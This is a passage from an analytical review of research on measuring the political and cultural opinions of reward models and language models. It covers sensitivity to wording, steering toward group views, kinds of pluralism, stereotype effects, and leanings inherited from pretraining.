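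The ratio shows whether a single test can tell models apart, but to find out whose views a model matches, a researcher should divide by the spread between populations instead. If all 12 models gave nearly the same answer, $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ would be tiny and the ratio high, even if that answer plainly matched Swedish opinion and conflicted with Jordanian opinion. The ratio also describes single answers, and an average over 30 prompts is steadier. Averaging can't, however, remove a shift that affects every answer written in a friendly tone.

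Answers can also be unstable when the ratio is low. The median ratio for homosexuality was only 0.57, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under 25 of 29 alternative prompts. Nguyen and Ahmad call these changes "sign flips", but they count any change in the number as a flip. The standard deviation was 1.23 on a ten-point scale, so most of the changes must have been small.

All these prompts were in English. The language of a prompt can change the direction of a result as well as its size. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a study of people's and models' preferences in several languages, found that nearly all the models gave secular and self-expressive responses in English, but some moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

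### From the surveyed topics to others

To test extrapolability, Khan and colleagues used a 24-question survey of Hofstede's six dimensions with data for 65 countries. Each of the five models answered on behalf of 13 countries. The researchers grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then grouped them again using fewer dimensions. They compared the groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for a chance match and 1 for identical groups. With few dimensions, the match was close to chance. It rose above 0.8 only with many more, and part of that rise is automatic, because each added dimension brings the subset closer to the full set.

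The real survey data followed the same pattern, so the pattern isn't peculiar to language models. A country's individualism is a poor predictor of its attitude to long-term planning. For the same reason, a reward model's agreement with Southerners on the economy would be weak evidence that it agrees with them on religion. Santurkar and colleagues had already found that the group closest to a language model overall was often not the closest on a given topic.

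A model can match people's average answers to many separate questions and still be wrong about which views the same people hold together. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) introduces a "self-correlation distance" to account for these connections.

Khan and colleagues tested steerability by asking the models to answer the 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions as people from each of 15 countries would. With a prompt from earlier research, the average distance between a model and a country was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. With a prompt that software optimised on half of the questions, the ratio was 1.94. They concluded that people in another country are a better guide to a country's opinions than a model told to imitate that country's people.

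That comparison puts the model at a disadvantage. GlobalOpinionQA contains only the share of each country's respondents who chose each option, so a country's answers have to be summarised, for example as an average, while a model chooses one option per question. Averages lie closer together than individual answers do. If people typically differ from their national average by 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1, slightly less than one answer step, a randomly chosen person would also have a ratio of about 2. The optimised prompt may therefore have done about as well as a real respondent, but the prompt from earlier research did much worse.

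### From survey answers to open-ended writing

Röttger and colleagues had Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts that took a clear stance on the same 62 propositions. Mistral mostly agreed with 23 of the propositions in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed with them in its writing, and GPT-3.5 did the same with 19. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any proposition. A general tendency to agree in one format or disagree in the other would explain this better than about 20 separate changes of opinion. The models also contradicted themselves when the type of text changed, on 10 and 13 propositions respectively.

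Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, likewise found only a weak correlation between the values that five small models expressed in short answers and in long ones. The correlation between long answers with different numbers of arguments was similarly weak. If a model's long answers don't predict one another, a survey can't predict how the model writes in general.

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. GPT-4 wrote most of their 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, along with paraphrases and translations. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were fairly consistent across paraphrases, related questions, four languages, and multiple-choice and open-ended formats. On an inconsistency scale where 0.46 is a complete reversal between two options, Llama 3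 70B averaged 0.19 across questions on the same topic, compared with 0.29 for human participants.

The comparison with people favours the models because participants gave one answer per question, while the models' answers were probabilities. A person who is almost undecided may say yes once and no the next time, which counts as a complete reversal, but a model that moves from 55% to 45% counts as nearly unchanged. A model that always split its probability evenly would be perfectly consistent, which could be why the base models came out more consistent than their fine-tuned versions. Consistency was also worst on the topics where opinions matter most. Llama 3's inconsistency was about 0.4 on euthanasia and zero on women's rights.

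Differences in model size explain some of the disagreement among these studies, but not all of it, because GPT-4o did well in Moore and colleagues' tests and badly in Khan and colleagues' tests. The type of change probably matters more, since Moore and colleagues mainly reworded questions, while Khan and colleagues changed the order of the options and the form of the answer. Researchers also disagree on the direction of the effect. *GYROval* (2026) contrasts the near-even answers that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found after correcting for option order with a finding that cultural leanings grow stronger when models can answer freely.

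### What reward models avoid

Elle argues that reward models avoid much of this trouble, and that is right in two respects. Unlike an LLM judge, a trained reward model can't refuse to score an answer, and it gives the same text the same score each time, so $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is zero.

The objection that it is artificial to make a chatbot choose between two political statements is also weaker for reward models, because they are built to compare replies and any preference they have will affect the policy's training. A researcher can also score a neutral reply alongside the opposing ones. If the neutral reply scores higher than both, the gap between the other two matters less.

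A reward model's preferences can change with wording and formatting. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of change to RewardBench examples, including typos, paraphrases and extra spaces around punctuation. The changes should have left the better answer ahead, but the accuracy of ten leading reward models fell substantially, sometimes to below chance. In the mathematics examples, the correct answers had always used one layout and the wrong answers another. Swapping the layouts cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

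Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model in the standard way. Paraphrasing alone lowered its accuracy by 5.0 percentage points on ordinary chat and 11.8 points on safety examples. When they added a penalty for scoring paraphrases differently, the losses fell to 1.4 and 3.9 points. RewardBench pairs a better answer with a worse one, so the score gaps are probably wider than those between two reasonable opinions. Rewording may therefore reverse a preference more easily on contested questions.

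The length of an answer option can also distort the measured opinion. One OpinionQA question asks whether it will be good or bad for the United States when most of the population is non-white. The options include "A very good thing" and the longer "Neither a good nor bad thing". Since preference data often favour longer answers, a reward model could give the neutral option a high score for its length and appear neutral about the change.

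Elle used a single prompt format, which listed the numbered options and then gave one of them as the answer. In an appendix, Elle varied the order, labels and display of the options for one question, about whether robots or computers will take over the respondent's work. Across 265 combinations of format, model and steering prompt, Elle found no significant difference in how the options ranked. This is weak evidence of stability. The combinations included different reward models, which are unlikely to all rank the options the same way, so the test may have been unable to detect real differences. If it compared the ranks within each combination, every combination would have the same ranks, one to four, whichever option ranked first.

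Training as a reward model may still make a model's judgments somewhat more stable. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) compares models that judge whether a robot has completed a task. Rephrasing the instruction changed the judgments of dedicated reward models much less than those of general-purpose models. Whether a robot has completed a task has a correct answer, though, so this may not hold for political or moral questions.

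### Stable directions and unstable levels

A model's general direction may be reliable even if its exact position isn't, and there is good support for this. Röttger and colleagues' two models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant, and all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place were on the self-expression side of the map. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites research by David Rozado in which language models leaned the same way on a range of political tests. For reward models, Christian and colleagues found that scores for "the best thing ever" and "the greatest thing ever" were highly correlated in all ten models. In later work, they varied the adjective, the ending ("ever", "of all time" or "in the world") and the request for a single word, so that their results wouldn't depend on one phrasing.

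Averages over many items should be steadier than single answers. Suppose wording affects each pair of statements at random, and the left-leaning statement scores higher 60% of the time. Over 1,000 pairs, the measured share will nearly always be between 57% and 63%. With one pair, a researcher would get the opposite result four times in ten. Random wording effects are therefore a small threat to the left lean that Fulay and colleagues found in 13,855 pairs, but a serious one to Ghate and colleagues' finding about God, which comes from a single conversation.

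The reply is weaker for other rankings. Wu and colleagues showed that rewording can reverse how a reward model ranks two answers. Elle found a fairly consistent order of social groups across models but didn't test whether it held across formats. Even a stable direction may come from something all the formats share. Nguyen and Ahmad suggest that the Western lean may come as much from a short set of English questions as from the training data, since Chinese-built Qwen models showed it too.

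Perfect stability is also the wrong standard, because people's own preferences depend on wording. In a small survey for *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), 15 people rated differently framed versions of the same requests on a 100-point scale. Ratings shifted by 17.7 points on average, but the survey covered only two pairs of requests, and only one shift was statistically significant. A reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly would reproduce such shifts, so its instability matters only where it exceeds the human level.

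### Checks for a sound measurement

The results above suggest the following checks for anyone measuring a reward model's opinions:

1. Present each question as bare options, full sentences and whole replies, and report the results separately.
2. Reword the prompts and the answers, and include negated versions. As *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) argues, two paraphrases may legitimately mean slightly different things, whereas a researcher can specify in advance how a negation should change the answer.
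3. Shuffle any options listed in the prompt, and match the lengths of the answers.
4. Score a neutral reply and a polite refusal alongside the opposing replies.
5. Translate the prompt and the replies together, and have fluent speakers check them.
6. Compare the variation across all these versions with the differences between the human groups in question, and with how much people's own answers vary.
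7. Find the closest group on half of the topics, then see whether it is also the closest on the other half.
8. Subtract the agreement that a model with no opinion would get.
9. Choose the formats and the analysis before scoring anything, as Khan and colleagues recommend, and have someone else try to overturn the result.

Röttger and colleagues add that researchers should limit their claims to the setting they tested. A study could support the claim "this reward model prefers secular replies to English questions about raising children", but it would need evidence from many more settings to support "this reward model is secular".

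The format checks would not take much compute. Elle used eight consumer graphics cards to score three answers to each of 31,372 BBQ questions, or about 94,000 answers per model. Running the 493 OpinionQA questions in 20 formats would take about half as many scores.

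## Whether a reward model can be steered to a group's views

Most of the leanings described so far are default opinions, which a model has when the prompt contains nothing about the user. Steerability is how far the scores move towards the actual views of a person or group when the prompt describes that person or group. Khan and colleagues found that language models imitated people from other countries erratically. But a reward model only has to recognise an answer the group would favour, which should be easier than producing one.

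For a group $g$, one can measure steerability as a change in the agreement score:

$$\text{gain}(g) = A(D_{M \mid g}, D_g) - A(D_M, D_g)$$

Here $D_g$ is the group's opinion distribution, $D_M$ is the model's default distribution, and $D_{M \mid g}$ is the model's distribution when the prompt describes the group. If agreement with Southerners rises from 0.80 to 0.85 when the prompt mentions the South, the gain is 0.05. A negative gain means the description moved the scores away from the group's views.

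### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can accommodate people who disagree. The definitions were written for models that write answers, but they also apply to scores. Suppose a user asks whether the state should execute murderers, in a country where 60% of people say yes.

- An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. A reward model of this kind would give its highest score to a reply that sets out the main positions.
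- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. A reward model of this kind would predict a 60/40 split between a reply in favour and a reply against.
- A steerably pluralistic model reflects a given attribute or perspective on request. A reward model of this kind would score the reply in favour higher when the prompt describes a supporter of the death penalty, and the reply against higher when it describes an opponent.

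A reward model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, if a country splits 60/40 on a question and the model predicts that split whoever is asking, it matches the country exactly but can't be steered to a particular group's views.

Each kind of pluralism also depends on a contestable choice. Overton pluralism requires a line between reasonable and unreasonable answers, and a badly drawn line produces false balance. Distributional pluralism requires a target population, and a model that copies that population will repeat its harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are. Steerable pluralism requires a list of permitted attributes, since few developers would want a model that adopts a racist's views on request. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that researchers should state whose judgments define success, whether the whole population's,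 a country's or a subgroup's. A claim that a reward model can be steered to Southerners' views must therefore be based on Southerners' own survey answers.

### Describing a group in the prompt

Elle ran this test on the seven reward models from the earlier experiments, putting a description of a group before each OpinionQA question. The descriptions covered 12 traits: age, sex, race, region, citizenship, education, income, marital status, political ideology, party, religion and attendance at religious services. Each description was written in three forms. For living in the South, for example, the "bio" form was a first-person statement about living there, the "portray" form was an instruction to answer as if the model lived there, and the "QA" form was a question about which region the model lived in, followed by the answer.

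A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired measurements tend to differ in one direction, compared agreement with and without each form. The effect sizes run from 0 to 1, and researchers usually call values around 0.1 small. The last column, calculated from Elle's test statistics, shows how the changes split between the two directions, with larger changes counting for more.

| Form of description | Effect size | Balance of changes |
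|---|---|---|
| Bio | 0.086 | 55 to 45 |
| Portray | 0.148 | 59 to 41 |
| QA | 0.064 | 54 to 46 |

Elle writes that steering had almost no statistically significant effects, but also reports p-values below 0.001 for all three forms of steering. The sample size probably explains this discrepancy. The test statistics fit 3,451 comparisons, which is exactly seven models times 493 questions, and is enough to make even a very small difference significant. If this reconstruction is right, each comparison combined all the groups, so gains for some groups may have cancelled out losses for others.

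The test also counted changes in either direction, so a significant result doesn't mean that steering helped. When Elle ranked the agreement scores group by group, most models did better with no description. Agreement barely changed for Beaver, DeBERTa and Pythia 7B. Elle concluded that describing a group didn't reliably help.

For some of these models, the scale of the scores may have hidden a response to the description. If a description changes a reward model's shares from 26/25/25/24 to 24/25/25/26, it has reversed the order of the options, but agreement with any group changes by at most 0.02. A model that scores one option ten points above the rest can cut that lead to eight and still give the option nearly all the probability. Comparing the options' ranks with and without the description would have revealed the reversal, but only the raw scores would show the smaller lead.

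### Stating a person's values

Ghate and colleagues designed EVALUESTEER to give models much more information. They took value profiles from 18 real respondents to the World Values Survey, each with a different combination of values, such as religious and materialist. Each profile restates the person's survey answers in about 200 sentences, for example that God is not important in the person's life. They combined each value profile with each of 16 style profiles to create 288 imaginary users. The style profiles cover every combination of four choices about how answers are written: long or short, hard or easy to read, confident or tentative, and warm or cold.

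Ten of the 24 conversations were based on the items behind the cultural map, and the other 14 on other survey questions. For each user, conversation and style choice, the researchers made six pairs of replies. In four pairs, the replies took different stances, and the correct choice was the reply closer to the user's values. In the other two, the replies took the same stance in different styles, and the correct choice was the reply in the user's preferred style. Multiplying 288 users by 24 conversations, four style choices and six pairs gives 165,888 comparisons.

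In one item, the user asks, "Should I believe in God?" The profile describes someone who considers God unimportant and likes long, complex, tentative and warm answers. Reply A calls belief a personal decision and describes people who find meaning in relationships, hobbies or humanism instead. Reply B presents faith as a source of purpose, comfort and moral guidance. The correct answer is A, but the model can't identify it by length because both replies are long. It has to use one relevant sentence from a profile that also covers the person's neighbours, trust in the World Bank and use of radio news.

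A model could also get this item right without using the profile, because reply A is the more neutral of the two and all six models in the study favoured secular replies by default. A devout user is a better test of whether the model uses the profile, because the correct answer is then B and a model that always picks A would get it wrong.

Without a profile, the best-performing model chose correctly in about 42% of comparisons, somewhat below the 50% that Ghate and colleagues expected from guessing. With the full profile, it reached about 75%. If a model follows the profile in a share $f$ of comparisons and guesses in the rest, its accuracy is

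$$f + \frac{1-f}{2}$$

An accuracy of 75% then means the profile determined the choice only half the time. Replacing the 50% for guessing with the observed 42% raises $f$ to 57%.

Reasoning before the verdict helped some LLM judges find the relevant sentence in a user's profile. When the prompt gave priority to values, reasoning raised GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy from 67% to 74% on most of the style choices. In one conversation about religion with a secular user, the model picked the faith-affirming reply when it answered directly, but picked the secular reply when it reasoned first and noted the profile's statement about God. Reasoning lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from about 60% to 55%.

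### What the ceiling of 99% means

Ghate and colleagues contrast the 75% with an accuracy of over 99% when the prompt contains only the relevant values and style preferences. This high figure is built into the benchmark, because before testing they gave GPT-4.1 the relevant facts and kept only the conversations in which it always chose the intended reply. A strong model can therefore solve every item, so the tested models' errors don't come from impossible questions. But the filter also removed items on which a sensible judge might hesitate, so accuracy on ordinary conversations would probably be lower in every condition.

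The gap of about 25 points is hard to interpret because GPT-4.1 isn't one of the six models tested. Part of the gap may be due to GPT-4.1 being a stronger model, not to the length of the profile. A fairer comparison would test each model on the same pairs twice, once with the full profile and once with only the relevant sentences.

Some of the missing accuracy may come from unusually mixed profiles rather than error. For each combination of values, the researchers chose the respondent whose answers varied most. The person in the example thinks that gay couples make equally good parents but wouldn't want gay neighbours, and believes both that immigration strengthens cultural diversity and that it raises crime. A model given this whole profile might reasonably be uncertain about a reply on immigration, but its answer is scored against a single statement.

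The items may also be easier than they look. Reply A mentions people who "do not consider God to be an important aspect of their lives", which nearly repeats the sentence in the profile. A model could match the two phrases without understanding secular values. GPT-4o wrote the replies under an instruction not to quote the survey, but the instruction also suggested including the stance through an example of someone who holds it, which makes this kind of repetition more likely.

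Three annotators checked 200 of the replies and rated nearly all acceptable for stance, style and relevance. Nobody asked the survey respondents which replies they would prefer. The benchmark assumes people like answers that share their views, but few of the PRISM participants studied by Yao and colleagues gave this as their reason for a choice.

### Style wins over values

In some pairs, one reply matched only the user's preferred stance and the other matched only the user's preferred style. When the prompt didn't say which mattered more, all six models chose the reply with the preferred style more often, by an average of 33 percentage points (about 66% to 34%). The largest margin, 47 points, was for Skywork's Qwen-based model, one of the two trained reward models.

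The profiles contained about 200 sentences on values and only four on style, so the relevant value may have been harder to find. Ghate and colleagues tested this by cutting the values to four sentences, at least one of which was relevant, but the models still favoured style. A likely reason is that a reply's length and warmth are obvious from its text, while a model has to infer what the reply implies about God.

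Ashkinaze and colleagues found a similar tendency in models that learned from examples, in an experiment described in the LessWrong post *do llms learn our preferences or just our behaviors*. The examples always paired a user's preferred value with a particular writing style, such as kindness with formality. When the researchers then separated the two, nine models followed the value only 30% of the time on average and otherwise followed the style. The models chose correctly when told which option expressed which value, so they could represent the value but hadn't inferred that the user cared about it.

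If religious users in some preference data also tend to like warm answers, a reward model steered by their past choices may learn to favor warmth without learning their religious views. Tests that vary only the stance would not detect this, and tests that vary both stance and warmth could make the steering look successful.

### Why the two studies disagree

Elle found almost no response to steering and Ghate and colleagues found a large one, but they steered with different information. Elle used demographics, and knowing that someone is a woman or lives in the Midwest is little help in predicting whether she expects robots to take over her job. Ghate and colleagues used people's values, such as that God is unimportant to someone, which is almost enough to predict which of two replies about God that person would choose. Even a perfect reward model would respond much less to the demographics.

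The studies also set different standards for steering. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) places personalised reward models under steerable pluralism and lists OpinionQA as a test of distributional pluralism. Elle combined the two kinds of pluralism, so a reward model had to respond to the description and reproduce the spread of the group's answers. In EVALUESTEER, it only had to pick the right reply from two.

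The studies also tested different kinds of models. Elle ran older trained reward models, mostly built to score ordinary chatbot answers, on bare survey options. Four of the six models in EVALUESTEER were LLM judges, which were prompted to decide what a specific user would prefer. The training data for reward models seldom includes a long description of a user followed by a question, and training does little to make them score answers according to such a description. Trained reward models can still be steered, since the two Skywork models in EVALUESTEER did respond to profiles, though they did better on style than on values.

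These explanations are compatible, and a fairly inexpensive experiment could separate them. Researchers could give Elle's reward models the stated values, give LLM judges the group labels, and test both on the same pairs of full replies. If the older reward models followed stated values but not labels, the main cause would be the kind of information they were given. If they followed neither, the main cause would be the models themselves.

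### Results on newer models

The models available in 2026 have not obviously solved the problem. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of what a particular user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one reply that met these wishes and one that deliberately did not, and people checked that both were good answers in general.

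Gemini 3 Flash was also the most accurate judge, at 72% to 76% depending on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67% to 74%, GPT-5.1 scored 65% to 71%, and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored 67% to 72%. Gemini may have had an advantage in judging its own writing.

Although the benchmark is about personalisation, these figures measure the models' default preferences. The models saw the question and the two replies but nothing about the user, because adding a raw profile lowered the accuracy of standard reward models. Ma and colleagues explain the above-chance scores by an overlap between what these users wanted and what people want in general. Human raters scored the rejected replies up to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness on a five-point scale, which supports this explanation. The 76% here is close to the 75% in EVALUESTEER only by coincidence, because the models here had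 no profile and those in EVALUESTEER had a very long one.

Reward models trained for personalisation did no better. Five methods, all applied to Llama 3.1 8B, scored between 49% and 68%. However, the benchmark has only one question per user, and some of these methods normally learn from several, so the result is better evidence of how much data they need than of whether they can work.

Steering can also have unintended effects. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) asked language models to rewrite texts to a target, such as a given reading difficulty, and found that other attributes changed too, even with strong models. Better prompts and further training didn't remove these side effects. A reward model steered towards religious replies might likewise start to favour longer or more formal ones. An evaluation should therefore check that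 the reward model's scores for replies about arithmetic or cookery stay the same when the prompt mentions the user's faith.

### The stereotype objection

Even a reward model that responds strongly to "the user is from the South" might be responding to a stereotype. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes can oversimplify people's views, and suggest evaluating attributes in combination, such as religion and age. In the European data of Wightman and colleagues, even 16 traits together left most of the differences between people unexplained, so a model steered by one trait would be wrong about many individuals.

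Elle's agreement score penalises exaggeration. Suppose 60% of Southerners choose the first of two options. A model that splits its shares evenly has an agreement of 0.90 with them. If mentioning the South moves its shares to 95/5, it has moved in the right direction, but agreement falls to 0.65. Some of the steered models that did worse in Elle's tests may have overshot in this way, and others may not have responded to the description, but the published results don't distinguish between the two.

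Elle also used StereoSet to check whether describing the user made five of the reward models favour stereotypes about other people. Beaver had shown no clear preference without a description, but with one it chose the stereotype significantly more often than its opposite in 73% of the tests. LLM-Blender did so in 92%, though it already favoured stereotypes without one. DeBERTa chose the opposite of the stereotype more often in 72%. A description can push a model toward or away from stereotypes even when it doesn't bring the model closer to the group's opinions.

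A better measure of steering would test its degree as well as its direction. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that receives example choices in the prompt. The researchers reverse a fraction $r$ of the examples, from none to all in steps of 10%, and record the share $\hat{p}(r)$ of new pairs on which the model follows the reversed preference. The calibration error is the average gap between the two:

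$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{11} \sum_{r} \left| \hat{p}(r) - r \right|$$

A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. A model that ignores the examples and chooses at random scores 0.27, and one that always adopts the majority view among the examples scores 0.18. The same idea would work for groups. If 70% of the examples came from Southerners who favour a policy and 30% from Southerners who oppose it, a well-calibrated reward model would still reflect the minority view.

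Using a person's stated values avoids the stereotype objection because the person supplies the opinion. But a company would have to collect and store its users' beliefs about God, abortion and immigration, which could be used to manipulate them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* identifies combining the first and third kinds of pluralism as an opportunity for research. For a question from a Southerner, the reward model would then give its highest score to a reply that covers the range of views people in the South hold.

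### Whether steerability makes the default matter less

A reward model's default views might seem unimportant if it could be steered to any reasonable set of values, because a developer could then describe the user in the prompt and get suitable scores. Conversely, Sorensen and colleagues argue that a model that can't be steered away from one outlook is of little use to people who don't share it.

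A model's answers after steering also depend on its default answers. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) reports that language models' default answers were skewed on questions closely related to a value and nearly neutral on unrelated ones, while steering moved the answers by a similar amount in both cases. Suppose a model starts at 0.4 on a scale from −1 (fully religious) to 1 (fully secular), and a description of the user moves it 0.5 toward that user's views. A secular user then gets 0.9 and a religious user gets −0.1. The model moved equally far for both, but only the secular user got answers that reflect their views.

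EVALUESTEER found that, with the same amount of information, the models were 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate for secular users than for traditional ones. The difference may be small because the items are clear-cut. When a profile is vague or doesn't cover the subject, the model's default has more influence.

Most of the time there is no profile at all, because people who ask whether to believe in God seldom attach their survey responses.

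## What comes from pretraining

Some of a reward model's default opinions may come from pretraining rather than from its preference data. Christian and colleagues turned this into a testable claim that two reward models trained on the same comparisons by the same method, but from different base models, will reward different things.

Such a difference would have to come from the base models, because nothing else varied. Showing that it came from the pretraining text requires more evidence, since base models also differ in size, design and, usually, instruction tuning.

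### Llama, Gemma and two kinds of words

Christian and colleagues began with ten published reward models that ranked well on RewardBench. Six were built on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2. To compare the models' values, they used two word lists that psychologists compiled to study how people write. "Agency" words concern a person's own goals, such as "success" and "freedom", and "communion" words concern relationships, such as "love" and "family".

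They scored 263 of these words as answers to 54 prompts. Half the prompts were variants of the "greatest thing" question, and half asked for the worst thing. For each model and prompt, they recorded the median rank of the words in each list.

When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. Reward models tend to score common words higher, possibly because of pretraining, but this tendency alone would not explain the reversal. If agency words were simply more familiar to the Llama-based models, those models would have ranked them higher on both kinds of prompt.

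The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the results follow a bell curve, a random result from one family would be higher than a random result from the other about 61% of the time. The Llama-based models also prefer agency only relative to the Gemma-based models. Their ten highest-scoring tokens included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3, while the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

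A second set of word lists covered five moral concerns. The Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher as the best thing, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference on care reversed when the models ranked words as the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the family that ranked the words higher as the best thing also ranked them higher as the worst, so those differences may reflect familiarity with the words rather than values.

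Differences between published models could have causes other than the base model, such as size. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. In their 2025 study of ten leading models, Christian and colleagues tried to separate such factors statistically. The base model alone accounted for about 27% of the variance in how similar two models' word rankings were. Once they also included developer, size and position on RewardBench, the base model's effect was no longer significant at the 5% level. But the three large Gemma-based models were also the three highest on RewardBench, so controlling for position partly controlled for the base model too.

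Two models from that study can be compared more closely because the same developer trained both on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "love", while the Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest. Such a ranking can be fragile. In the Llama-based model, "freedom" scored 3.36, "LOVE" in capitals 3.25 and "love" in lower case 2.28. By the Bradley-Terry formula, "freedom" would beat "LOVE" 53% of the time and "love" 75% of the time. Capitalising "love" raised its score by 0.97, far more than the 0.11 between "freedom" and "LOVE". This is a good reason to use long word lists and many prompts, as the 2026 study did, and to draw little from any model's highest-scoring word.

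### The same split before preference training

If the reward models inherited these leanings, the language models they started from should have them too. Christian and colleagues tested two small ones, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, by calculating the probability that each would answer the 54 prompts with each of 82 agency and communion nouns. The instruction-tuned versions showed the same pattern as the reward models, including the reversal when asked for the worst thing. The versions that had only been pretrained did too, and this is the only result in the study that tests pretraining alone.

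The researchers also expressed the difference between the two language models as an implicit reward, using the extension of DPO described earlier:

$$\hat{r}_{1 \to 2}(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

Here $\pi_1$ is Gemma, $\pi_2$ is Llama, and $c(x)$ is a constant for each prompt. Apart from that constant, a word gets a high score when Llama assigns it a higher probability than Gemma does.

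This log-ratio has a practical flaw. Most of the tokens in a vocabulary are nonsense as answers, and both models give them tiny probabilities. One tiny probability can still be thousands of times another, so nonsense would dominate the top and bottom of the ranking. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

$$\text{MWLR}(x, y) = \frac{\pi_1(y \mid x) + \pi_2(y \mid x)}{2} \, \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}$$

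The table shows the effect of this weighting with invented probabilities.

| Answer | Gemma | Llama | Log-ratio | Weighted log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 10% | 60% | 1.79 | 0.63 |
| Love | 70% | 20% | −1.25 | −0.56 |
| A fragment of code | 0.0000001% | 0.001% | 9.21 | 0.00005 |

The code fragment best distinguishes Llama from Gemma by the plain log-ratio. After weighting, "Freedom" is at one end of the ranking and "Love" is at the other. The weighted score is better understood as a measure of which words account for the visible difference between the two models. It is no longer strictly a reward, because training Gemma on it would not produce Llama.

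To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". They then compared the copy with the original. The ten words with the highest weighted scores were the ten they had trained the copy to use.

In the real comparison of Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma 2 2B, "Freedom" scored highest among about 85,500 shared tokens, at 0.50, and "Love" scored second lowest, at −0.39. The lowest score, −0.51, was for the symbol that starts bold text, so the biggest difference on Gemma's side was in formatting. Some tokens on Llama's side are also hard to classify, including "Friend" and fragments such as "Un" and "Har", which could be the beginnings of "Unity" and "Harmony".

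The researchers repeated the comparison, pairing each instruction-tuned Llama 3 model of up to 70 billion parameters with each of the three Gemma 2 models. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap was generally wider for larger models. The result is therefore unlikely to be specific to two small models. However, the weighted score is calculated from the same kind of probabilities as the first test, so it adds little independent evidence for the split.

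### Training reward models on the same comparisons

To test the claim directly, Christian and colleagues trained new reward models, starting from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They trained one from each on each of five sets of comparisons, using identical settings. One set was a full collection from Skywork, with about 77,000 pairs. The other four were subsets of Unified Feedback, with 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs.

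Copies of the two Skywork-trained models were saved every 1,000 steps. The gap between the models on agency and communion words was widest in the first copies, narrowed over the next few, and barely narrowed further in the 5,600 steps after the fourth copy. Each step used 16 comparisons, so by the fourth copy each model had processed about 64,000 and had not yet finished the first of two passes through the data.

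The changes in individual words show that the comparisons also influenced the scores. The Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" and "volunteers" lower. The Llama-based model moved the other way, scoring "families" and "compromises" higher and "accuracy" lower. The same data moved both models towards a point between their starting positions.

The source of the comparisons made little difference to the gap between the models, but the gap shrank as the number of comparisons grew and had nearly closed at about 100,000 pairs. Taken alone, this result would make inheritance a problem mainly for small projects. Skywork-Reward-V2, the family of reward models described earlier, used 26 million pairs, about 245 times as many as the largest of these runs.

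Two further results count against that reassuring reading. A third reward model, built from Qwen2.5 3B, favoured communion words even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the Llama-based model did not narrow during training on the Skywork data and remained after training on 106,000 pairs from the other collection. The researchers also found a wide gap between published Llama-based and Gemma-based models whose developers had used more than 630,000 pairs. Those developers had used a different method, which keeps the language model's original output layer and penalises changes that would damage its ability to write. That penalty could easily preserve old leanings too, so this result doesn't show what 630,000 pairs would do under ordinary training.

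The number of pairs relevant to a given value probably matters more than the total. Comparisons of computer programs or recipes provide little information about love and freedom, so a collection of millions could contain only a few thousand relevant pairs. The training method may also have limited how much the models could change. Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original network unchanged. Full training might erase more of what the models learned in pretraining.

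Liu and colleagues studied models that write answers rather than score them. They gave copies of a pretrained Llama model Democratic or Republican leanings of different strengths, then trained them further on an even mixture of both parties' answers. A second round of training on example answers removed the leaning. DPO left it nearly intact, and the most partisan copies needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become balanced.

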